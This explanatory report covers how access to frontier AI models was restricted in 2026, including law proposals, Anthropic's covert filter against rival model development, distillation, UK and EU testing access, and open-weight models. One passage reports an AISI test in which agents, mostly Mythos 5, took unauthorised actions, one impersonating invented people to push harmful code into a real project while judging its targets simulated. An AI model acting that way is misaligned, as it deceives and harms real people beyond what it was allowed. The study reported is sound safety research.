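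Smaller developers also complain that rules only the largest companies have read may favour those companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition wanted the framework published.

### Proposals for a release process set by law

Congress could replace these informal arrangements with a law. Representative Lori Trahan, who objected when officials vetted GPT-5.6's customers, co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. The Center for American Progress calls that bill and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to address some of the problems, and has proposed further safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

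Any such law would have to cover both situations that arose in June, when the government removed Fable 5 after people had started using it and delayed the public release of GPT-5.6. An emergency shutdown may require action within hours, but a planned release leaves time for testing, written reasons and a reply from the developer.

#### Who decides

The NSA's director currently decides which models the order covers, and other officials influence releases through requests and negotiations. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the task force behind the December deadlines. The FRONTIER Act would instead put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Trahan argues that AI governance belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

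Intelligence agencies know more about how attackers would use a model, so a civilian agency would still need their help. But it would have some experience to draw on, because CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has already evaluated GPT-5.6 and Fable 5's safeguards.

The Center for American Progress would allow the president to restrict a model temporarily, under rules written by Congress. Amodei would give the government power to block risky training and would place evaluators inside the leading companies, so officials could intervene much earlier than they could through a review shortly before release.

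#### By what standard

Amodei's plan would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, so officials would have evidence on every frontier developer, including any that declined to volunteer. But mandatory tests would not settle how much risk is too much, which was the real disagreement over Fable 5. A useful standard would also take into account marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology.

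The Center for American Progress calls for clear processes and requirements but leaves their content to Congress. It defines frontier models relative to the best current ones, so a law using this definition could keep up with progress without a fixed technical threshold. The law would also stop covering a model once better ones appeared, even if that model remained just as dangerous.

Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would keep the existing order but add an outside check. She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She wants the Defense Department to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the extra step would take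 time. Independent experts might catch a badly designed test, but the process would remain classified, so the public would still have to take it on trust.

#### For how long

The executive order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have a model to themselves. The Center for American Progress wants restrictions to be temporary but does not suggest a maximum.

Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would slow research, because AI now does a growing share of it. The delay to GPT-5.6, by contrast, postponed sales while OpenAI could continue its research. Amodei's wait would also address the risk from unreleased models inside companies more directly than a limit on public access could. He opposes a general pause in development.

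#### With what appeal

The Center for American Progress makes the most specific proposals for challenging a restriction. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a power for Congress to override the president. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority officials used, so the government could not avoid them by turning to export controls as it did in June.

A right to sue would be of limited use unless courts acted quickly. The order against Fable 5 lasted only eighteen days, and Legion LegalTech's lawsuit ended without a ruling. A law could set a short deadline for a first hearing and require officials to give written reasons at once. It could also make a restriction expire unless officials justified renewing it.

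#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sacks had opposed slowing American developers before. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model, he warned that the United States could lose the AI race "if we bog ourselves down".

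The charge has some force, because testing, audits and resident evaluators cost money, and a large company can afford them more easily than a new rival. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support may show that competitors agree about the danger, but leading companies could also benefit from rules that make them harder to catch.

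The plan would also burden Anthropic, because it targets frontier developers and the wait before using a stronger model would slow the companies that are ahead. The threshold Congress set would largely determine whether the plan protected those companies from competition. If the rules applied only to models near the frontier, most small companies would be exempt, but a start-up would have to comply in full just as it became a serious competitor.

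Sacks's objection applies at least as well to the August framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft that most of their competitors never saw, and those competitors still cannot read the final version. Amodei, by contrast, made his proposal in public, and Congress would have to debate and vote on it before it became law.

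## Anthropic's limits on using Fable 5 to build rival models, and other commercial terms

Developers also restrict access without government involvement. They forbid customers to build competing models, turn some customers away because of their country or owners, and may ask for identity documents or keep records of what customers do. Anthropic went further with Fable 5. At launch, it deliberately made the model less helpful to people developing advanced language models and did not tell them when this happened.

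### A limit that customers could not see

In its launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic described filters for three kinds of request: hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. All three filters openly passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth filter only in the system card, the 319-page technical description it published with the model. It targeted work on "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Anthropic's examples were the design of AI chips, the infrastructure for spreading training across many chips, and pretraining pipelines, which prepare huge amounts of text and feed it to a new model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage on his blog the next day, after finding it through a post by Jonathon Ready headed "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know".

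Fable 5 still answered these requests, but less effectively. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces Anthropic's list of methods for limiting its effectiveness. Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model processed it, use steering vectors (sets of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training only a small number of weights to change the model's behaviour).

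Anthropic estimated that the filter would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but it could have affected much of the work of a company that trains language models. If the company's training code ran badly, its engineers could not have known whether Fable 5 had reached the limit of its ability or Anthropic had weakened the answer. Researchers measuring how well the model does AI research would have had the same problem.

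The secrecy also fitted badly with Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026), which assesses the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI companies. The hidden filter deliberately held back other companies' research, although it was narrow and Anthropic had disclosed its existence. It was also hard to build, and early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5. Anthropic reported that the launched version did not increase the signs of distress it had been tracking.

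The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, however, Lambert found the filters for hacking and biology frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them, and noted that users were notified when a filter blocked something.

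Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Fortune also noted that developers had complained earlier in the year about unannounced changes to Anthropic's coding tool. The company revised the system card on 11 June but kept the limit. Willison (2026) wrote that dropping the whole category would have been much better. Customers had little time to try the visible version before the government's order of 12 June took Fable 5 offline.

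### What the filter blocks now

The filter applies to Fable 5 and to the later versions 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| | At launch | After the June correction | With Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a flagged request in Anthropic's apps | Weakened answer from Fable 5 | Answer from Opus 4.8 | Answer from Opus 5 |
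| Notice to the user | None | Yes | Yes |
| Examples of limited work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, chip design | The same | Distributed training infrastructure, chip design, kernels for certain non-standard chips |

A kernel is a low-level program that carries out a calculation on a chip, and a good one can make training much cheaper. Anthropic does not define "non-standard". It no longer lists pretraining pipelines as an example, but the filter may still cover them because the list gives only examples.

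When the filter blocks a request, API customers get a refusal labelled "frontier_llm" unless they have arranged for another model to take over. The filter checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic acknowledges in *Refusals and fallback* that harmless machine-learning work can trigger one too.

Anthropic also charges for a "frontier_llm" refusal even when the model has produced no output, while a hacking refusal at the same stage is free. If Opus then answers, the customer pays for that as well. The company says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and only in the categories with the fewest false alarms. It has not published the false-alarm rate, so customers cannot check whether the charge is fair.

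The filter could affect open projects as well as large rivals. Groups that train models together on machines belonging to many owners need distributed training infrastructure, one of the examples on Anthropic's list. Their models may be far from the frontier, but the filter may be unable to detect this from a piece of their code. Now that the block is visible, these groups at least know when to switch to another model.

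### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Anthropic argues on safety grounds that a model able to speed up AI research could leave the world less time to prepare for more dangerous systems. It says it worries about "accelerating other AI developers" whose models would pose similar risks, perhaps without similar safeguards. It also says it is uncertain how severe this risk is.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that the limit hinders competitors, and Anthropic's wording supports his reading. The system card has a section on "competitive use safeguards", and Anthropic's developer instructions define the blocked category as help with competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. The instructions do not mention the pace of AI research. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it was keeping the limit partly because of those terms and partly for national security.

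Anthropic's test results also weaken the safety case for these limits. The company judged Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5, to be much worse at AI research than its human engineers. Anthropic also did not see a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The model probably would not transform a rival's research either. Smaller gains could still matter if many developers made them at once, and later Fable models may speed up research more.

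One critic quoted by Fortune argued on X that "everyone else should have access" and that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. On this view, companies behind the leader would use its model only to catch up with what already exists. The argument is too simple, because a company close behind Anthropic could use Fable 5 to overtake it, and more companies at the frontier would probably race harder. But the critic does identify a weakness in Anthropic's position, which is that the leader's own research moves the frontier. The system card describes Anthropic's staff using Mythos 5 for AI research and engineering.

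Several kinds of evidence could help tell the two motives apart:

- **Exceptions for careful developers.** If weak safeguards are the concern, a rival with strong ones should be able to apply for full access. Anthropic has approval schemes for security work and biology research, but its published plans for wider access do not mention AI development. This counts towards the commercial explanation, although its contracts do let Anthropic approve individual customers.
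- **Comparison with other models.** Someone could give the same training problems to one team with Fable 5.2, another with Opus 5 and a third with the best open-weight model. If the teams did about equally well, the filter would be adding little safety.
- **What happens when rivals catch up.** Once customers can buy equally good help elsewhere, the safety benefit mostly disappears but the commercial one may not. Anthropic would have little safety reason to keep the filter.
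- **The range of work blocked.** A company trying only to protect its sales might also block people from building rival coding assistants, which compete directly with Anthropic's products. The filter concentrates on the work of training frontier models, which fits the safety explanation better.

The evidence so far suggests that both motives played a part. Anthropic could make its safety case more convincing by letting an independent body assess other developers' safeguards and giving full access to the developers that pass.

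### What the contracts forbid

The filter enforces only a small part of what customers agree to. Anthropic forbids business customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", such as by training competing AI models. Its consumer terms contain a similar ban, which includes developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models".

Read broadly, these terms could cover much ordinary software. Anthropic sells a coding tool, a research assistant and an office assistant, so many companies that build products on Claude compete with it in some way. Anthropic does not treat all of them as violating the terms, since it sells them API access to build those products. But a customer whose product becomes a serious rival has reason to worry about how Anthropic will interpret the wording.

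Anthropic says such restrictions are standard in the industry, and the two other leading American developers have them. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Google forbids developers to use the Gemini API to build models that compete with that service. The difference with Fable 5 was that Anthropic also made the product work less well for the forbidden purpose, so it did not have to identify an offender and close the account.

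### Distillation

Anthropic also tries to prevent distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to one model (the teacher), saves its answers and trains another model (the student) to give similar ones. Training adjusts the student's weights to maximise p(y | x), the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer y to prompt x, across all the saved pairs.

Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. If a rival distils a company's model, the resulting model may be much weaker than the original, but it can still have capabilities that the company spent heavily to develop.

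In the launch post, Anthropic gave a safety reason for blocking large-scale distillation. It said it had previously found attempts to train competing models "in authoritarian countries" on Claude's answers, and warned that others could release nearly as capable models without proper safeguards. This concern has a technical basis, because a model trained on Fable 5's answers lacks Anthropic's filters.

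Fable 5's reasoning is especially useful as training data because a model trained on it can learn the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Anthropic treats attempts to extract this reasoning more strictly than requests for help with AI development. At launch, Anthropic sent requests flagged as distillation to Opus 4.8. It now blocks attempts to extract reasoning and doesn't send them to another model.

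This rule can affect ordinary customers. For example, Claude might refuse a developer who asks it to fill in a "reasoning" field next to each answer to make mistakes easier to find. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead, or using a setting that shows a summary of the model's reasoning. These options are enough for most software, but they give less information to a researcher who wants to study how the model reached a conclusion.

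Anthropic made its most detailed accusation in February 2026, before the names Mythos and Fable were public. It said three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

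The figures come from Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. They show how much the companies queried Claude, but not how much their models improved as a result. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the Chinese developers' progress came from distillation and how much from their own research.

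### Thirty days of records

Anthropic began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 prompts and answers for 30 days because some kinds of misuse become visible only when a company compares many requests, as its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, hoping that a filter will miss one.

The rule affected businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts and answers. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data. By default, none of its staff can read it. Approved reviewers can read it in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

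These protections were not enough for many large customers. Banks, hospitals and law firms may be unable to let a supplier store confidential material, however carefully it does so. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. The rule therefore kept out organisations that nobody suspected of misuse, including some of the critical institutions that Anthropic wanted to help defend.

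Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers and announced a different system with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Customers will store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's software will still check the records for misuse, as The Stack points out, but the customer can decide who reviews anything it flags. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no retention, so Anthropic evidently did not consider the records essential in every case. The default for everyone else is still 30 days' retention.

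OpenAI had announced a comparable system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Besides the complaints, Anthropic had a commercial reason to change its rule, because a rival was offering better privacy. Customers who want help building frontier models have much less influence, because there are few of them and the largest are Anthropic's competitors.

### Identity, country and ownership

A company can enforce a ban on certain customers only if it knows who its customers are. TechRadar reported that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a passport or other government identity document before they could use "certain capabilities". Anthropic described this as part of its routine integrity checks. A contractor, Persona, collects the document and a selfie. Anthropic says it can view the records when needed, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy the images or use them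 for training. OpenAI had introduced identity checks a year earlier for organisations that wanted to use its most advanced models through the API.

Anthropic also restricts Claude to countries on a published list, which does not include China. In September 2025 it barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from an unsupported country, wherever the company operates.

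Anthropic's rule depends on who owns the user's employer, whereas the government's June order would have shut out every foreigner. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore, Anthropic's rule excludes the firm, even if all its staff are Singaporean. A Chinese citizen who works for a German company can use Claude under the same rule.

Ownership is harder to check than identity, because a passport doesn't show who owns the company behind an account. Anthropic has to rely on company registers or the customer's own declaration, and a chain of holding companies can make either unreliable. The 50% threshold also misses firms that a shareholder with a smaller stake controls in practice. Officials suspected the South Korean telecommunications company on the Mythos partner list of links to China, which a test of majority ownership might not have revealed.

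If Anthropic's February figures are right, three Chinese developers used Claude on a large scale despite the company's country ban. The ban works better on companies that follow the rules. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore loses access at once if it reports its owners honestly, but it can keep access by lying until Anthropic notices.

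## Access outside the United States

Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers, but other companies in its supported countries could still buy its public models. They had much less chance of getting its restricted models. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. Even the British government's AI testers, who had examined earlier Claude models before release, did not receive it.

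### Britain's testers lose their early access

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to measure what the most advanced models can do and how people might misuse them. Developers give it early access voluntarily. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's April 2026 test of a model that the public could not use.

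Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to go through pre-release testing without the UK's AISI, according to Kelly's (2026) *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic's decision to withhold access worried British officials, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Ticong's (2026) *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic did not explain the decision, according to IBTimes UK's (2026) *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency*.

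One possible reason is that AISI's own hacking tests went wrong in July. Ticong reports that AISI's researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, all but two of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent posed as invented people to try to get a maintainer to accept harmful code into a real open-source project. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' hacking safeguards. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests in response, but it never linked the incident to its decision on Mythos 5.1.

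A better explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped limit the launch of GPT-5.6. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

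A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". But Britain's AISI had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also limited to selected American organisations. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or US agencies had finished their earlier tests so quickly that going first did not delay AISI.

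The official's reasoning resembles the case for Project Glasswing, which gave defenders a head start on attackers. The reasoning is weaker here because AISI is a testing body, and letting it examine a model does not put that model on sale in Britain. The July incident did show that a tester can let a dangerous model reach real people. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its tests, but the official had not cited the incident as a reason for the request.

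### What a late test misses

A tester who gets a model after launch can still find its flaws, but the developer can no longer fix them before customers use the model. Ticong notes that Anthropic had previously given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. Anthropic changed its defences in response to the researchers' findings. OpenAI likewise worked to fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported in GPT-5.6.

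AISI's investigation of the July incident is an example of what outside access can produce. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original test in simulation and examined the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. A company has less reason than an independent body to publish such findings about its own product.

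Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is publicly known to have missed. On 28 September, AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. OpenAI had released Astra more than three weeks earlier, so the publication date does not show whether AISI had access to the model before launch.

The restriction was brief. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed its request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) said developers could again share models with AISI without going against the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Testing appears to have resumed by November, since the contents of *Fable and Mythos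 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on AISI's tests.

Britain regained its access without any new legal right to it, so Washington could make the same request before the next release. Meanwhile, Narayan was preparing to argue that AI developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce stricter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches at critical infrastructure companies. Britain can use those rules to learn of an attack on a power company, but not to make an American developer hand over an unreleased model.

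### The EU's powers over models sold in Europe

The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

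The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US AI Diffusion Rule. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition. Under Article 55 it must also:

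- test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, require access to a model so that experts can test it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

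The EU AI Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Its main criteria and duties are public, whereas the US framework for reviewing models is voluntary and secret. Developers can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice, while Executive Order 14409 gives companies no enforceable rights.

But the Act regulates models that companies offer in Europe and gives Europeans no right to a model that a company keeps elsewhere. If Anthropic offers a model only to American organisations, the Commission may have no basis for demanding access to it. The Mythos models complicate this because each has a public counterpart. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model, so the Commission could probably examine the underlying model through Fable, which is on general sale. It is less clear whether the Commission could insist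 on seeing Mythos, the configuration with fewer safeguards.

### Which Europeans received Mythos

At least one EU body, the cybersecurity agency, reportedly got access to Mythos Preview when Project Glasswing expanded in June. The export-control order then interrupted access to Mythos 5, and foreign partners waited longer than American ones to regain it. European companies and public bodies could not use Mythos 5.1 when it came out in September.

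Europeans' position had improved by November. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, and offered Fable 5.2 to all users. Anthropic has not published a list of approved users by country, so it is unclear how many Europeans the change helped.

The White House opposed an Anthropic plan to extend Mythos to about 70 more companies, citing concerns about both security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. If a developer doesn't have enough computing power to serve everyone, a bank in Frankfurt competes with US agencies for it, and the US government has an interest in which customers are served first.

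European researchers without special access rely heavily on what developers publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from Norway's Simula research centre, found that some headline results depended on internal test methods, large computing budgets or model versions that the public API does not offer. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat those tests, even if they can buy Fable 5. The review also found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

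### European computing and Mistral

Europe's largest efforts to build its own AI supply began before any of these restrictions. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Commission later proposed building up to five. Smaller public "AI factories", attached to European supercomputers, give start-ups and researchers computing time.

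Mistral AI, the French developer that published Mixtral, is the EU's best-known maker of general-purpose models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion of that. ASML's investment was private support from European industry, not a government subsidy.

The shutdown of Fable 5 strengthened the case for these existing plans. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the need for "tech sovereignty", meaning less reliance on American companies, was a major concern at the G7 summit, which took place within a week of the shutdown. Foreign leaders also knew they could not ignore the best models and use only their own. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the shutdown letter, led meetings at the summit about expanding access to advanced models.

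Governments also sought to cooperate more closely on testing. AISI agreed in May to work with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety on 30 June, the day the US government lifted its order. Such agreements let governments share skills and results, but none of the partners controls access to the leading American models.

### China's controls on its own models

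There is much less evidence about China's controls in 2026. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both China and the United States as tightening control over frontier models, but that description alone does not establish that China imposed anything like the June order. China's older rules show more clearly which powers it has.

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China must meet content and security requirements. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules do not cover organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They mainly control what people in China can use, so a model that fails the requirements there could still be available for download abroad.

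China also controls technology exports through a catalogue of items that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. In 2020 the government added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation and certain speech technologies. It could try to extend these controls to model weights, much as the United States did with the AI Diffusion Rule. A ban on publishing weights would be easier to enforce than the June order, because officials would need to stop only the developer and not check each user's nationality.

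Chinese developers were still publishing capable models in mid-2026. AISI tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with its US counterpart, CAISI. Any general ban by Beijing on releasing strong models did not prevent these releases. Beijing could still have pressured developers privately or restricted some models that they kept closed.

An American order can remove a closed model that a foreign company already relies on, as one did in June. A Chinese order could stop the next open-weight release but could not delete copies that people abroad had already downloaded. A foreign company that uses the Chinese developer's own API is as exposed to losing access as any Anthropic customer.

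### Whether dependence justifies a national model

Since June, it has been easy to argue for a national model, because a government that runs its own model on its own computers does not lose it when a US official signs a letter restricting access. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the US government had shown a willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use". He thought this undermined the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025 to sell allies complete packages of computing equipment and models.

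An interruption also has to do enough harm to justify the alternative. Fable 5 was offline for eighteen days, and most customers could go back to older Claude models. A longer ban on every American model would do far more harm, but it is unlikely because American companies would lose their foreign revenue and allies would move towards Chinese suppliers. These risks did not prevent the June order, however, and a country at odds with Washington has more reason to worry than Britain does.

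A rich country could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop one leading model. But to stay near the frontier, it would have to keep paying for new models, researchers, failed experiments and computers to serve its users. Buying access is far cheaper for most customers. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens sent to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million received.

A national model must also compete with models that anyone can download. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tests as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government can therefore protect itself against a shutdown by running downloaded weights on computers in its own country, without paying to train a model. If its own model would be weaker than the downloadable ones, the risk of a shutdown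 does not justify the cost of training it.

A gap of four to seven months matters more for some work than for others. A tax office that uses AI to summarise letters would hardly notice it. A team defending a power grid might notice it, because an attacker with a newer model could find flaws that the team's older model misses. Restrictions on Mythos-class models therefore hurt foreign governments most in cyber defence, where a national model is also least likely to be good enough.

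Countries have better reasons to train their own models than fear of a sudden shutdown. A government may not trust foreign weights with military secrets, since the developer could have trained in hidden behaviour that tests miss. Foreign developers may neglect a small language. They may also stop publishing weights, and a country without experienced engineers would then struggle to improve the models it already had. These are reasons to keep a capable team and enough computing power to adapt models, which costs much less than trying to match OpenAI.

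Even a country with its own national model would still depend partly on the United States. American companies design most advanced AI chips, and the United States restricts their export. Chips already in a European data centre would keep working after an export ban, so existing models could stay online, but training their successors would become harder each year. Europe has some leverage because makers of advanced chips need ASML's machines.

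For most countries, the cheapest protection is probably to buy the best foreign model for everyday use and keep a downloaded model ready for essential services. The fallback needs hardware, staff and regular practice in switching over. Without that practice, a hospital may discover only after its supplier goes offline that its software does not work with the downloaded model.

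## Kimi K3 and the spread of open-weight models

The quality of an open-weight fallback depends on which models' weights have been published. On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Anthropic began restoring Fable 5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best closed models then on sale. Some US officials responded by looking for ways to stop American companies from using Chinese models. Several of those companies had already built products on them, mostly for reasons unrelated to the June shutdown.

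### Kimi K3 against the closed models of July

Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights and works with both text and images, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot sold access to the model from the first day but promised to release the weights later, by 27 July.

Moonshot ranked K3 below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but above every other model it had tested. The coding scores and prices in Handy AI's *Model Drop* and The Decoder show how close the three were:

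| | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| Program Bench | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Price per million tokens sent | $3 | $10 | $5 |
| Price per million tokens received | $15 | $50 | $30 |

The testing company Arena asks people to compare models' answers without telling them which model produced each one. In its tests, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which creates the part of a website or app that users see. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with Sol.

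K3 was less of a bargain than its token prices suggest. The Decoder puts its cost at about $0.94 per task, similar to Sol's and about half that of Opus 4.8. K3's tokens are much cheaper than Sol's, so it presumably uses more of them per task. Moonshot's previous model, K2.7, cost only $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens.

Few organisations can run a model this large on their own machines. The weights of K3.1 Pro, K3's successor of the same size, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Most users will therefore have to rent computers or pay a company to host the model. But they can change hosts if one cuts them off, whereas no other host could offer Fable 5 during the shutdown.

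### A gap of about three months

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted back from the day the weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time.

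K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. The gap has not narrowed steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

Open models fall further behind closed ones every day until someone publishes a better open model. By 3 December K3.1 Pro, still the strongest open-weight model, was 93 days behind, because Fable 5.1 had reached the same score at the start of September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon had published its weights only two days earlier.

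Restrictions on closed models affect this measure because Raschka counts only models that the public can use. If Anthropic withholds a model, open-weight developers can appear to catch up without improving their own models. The measure is useful for an ordinary customer or an attacker without special access, but it may understate how far open-weight models trail the American companies' best unreleased models.

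The measured gap also depends on the tests used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used its own index and put the gap at four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. One possible reason is that developers prepare their models for the public tests, deliberately or not.

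K3.1 Pro's results vary in a similar way. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' main index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. But 问舟 reports that it came thirteenth on Agent Arena, which draws on more than 17,500 sessions of people using AI agents for real tasks. A company that switched to K3.1 Pro because of its index score might be disappointed.

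### Who uses Chinese weights, and why

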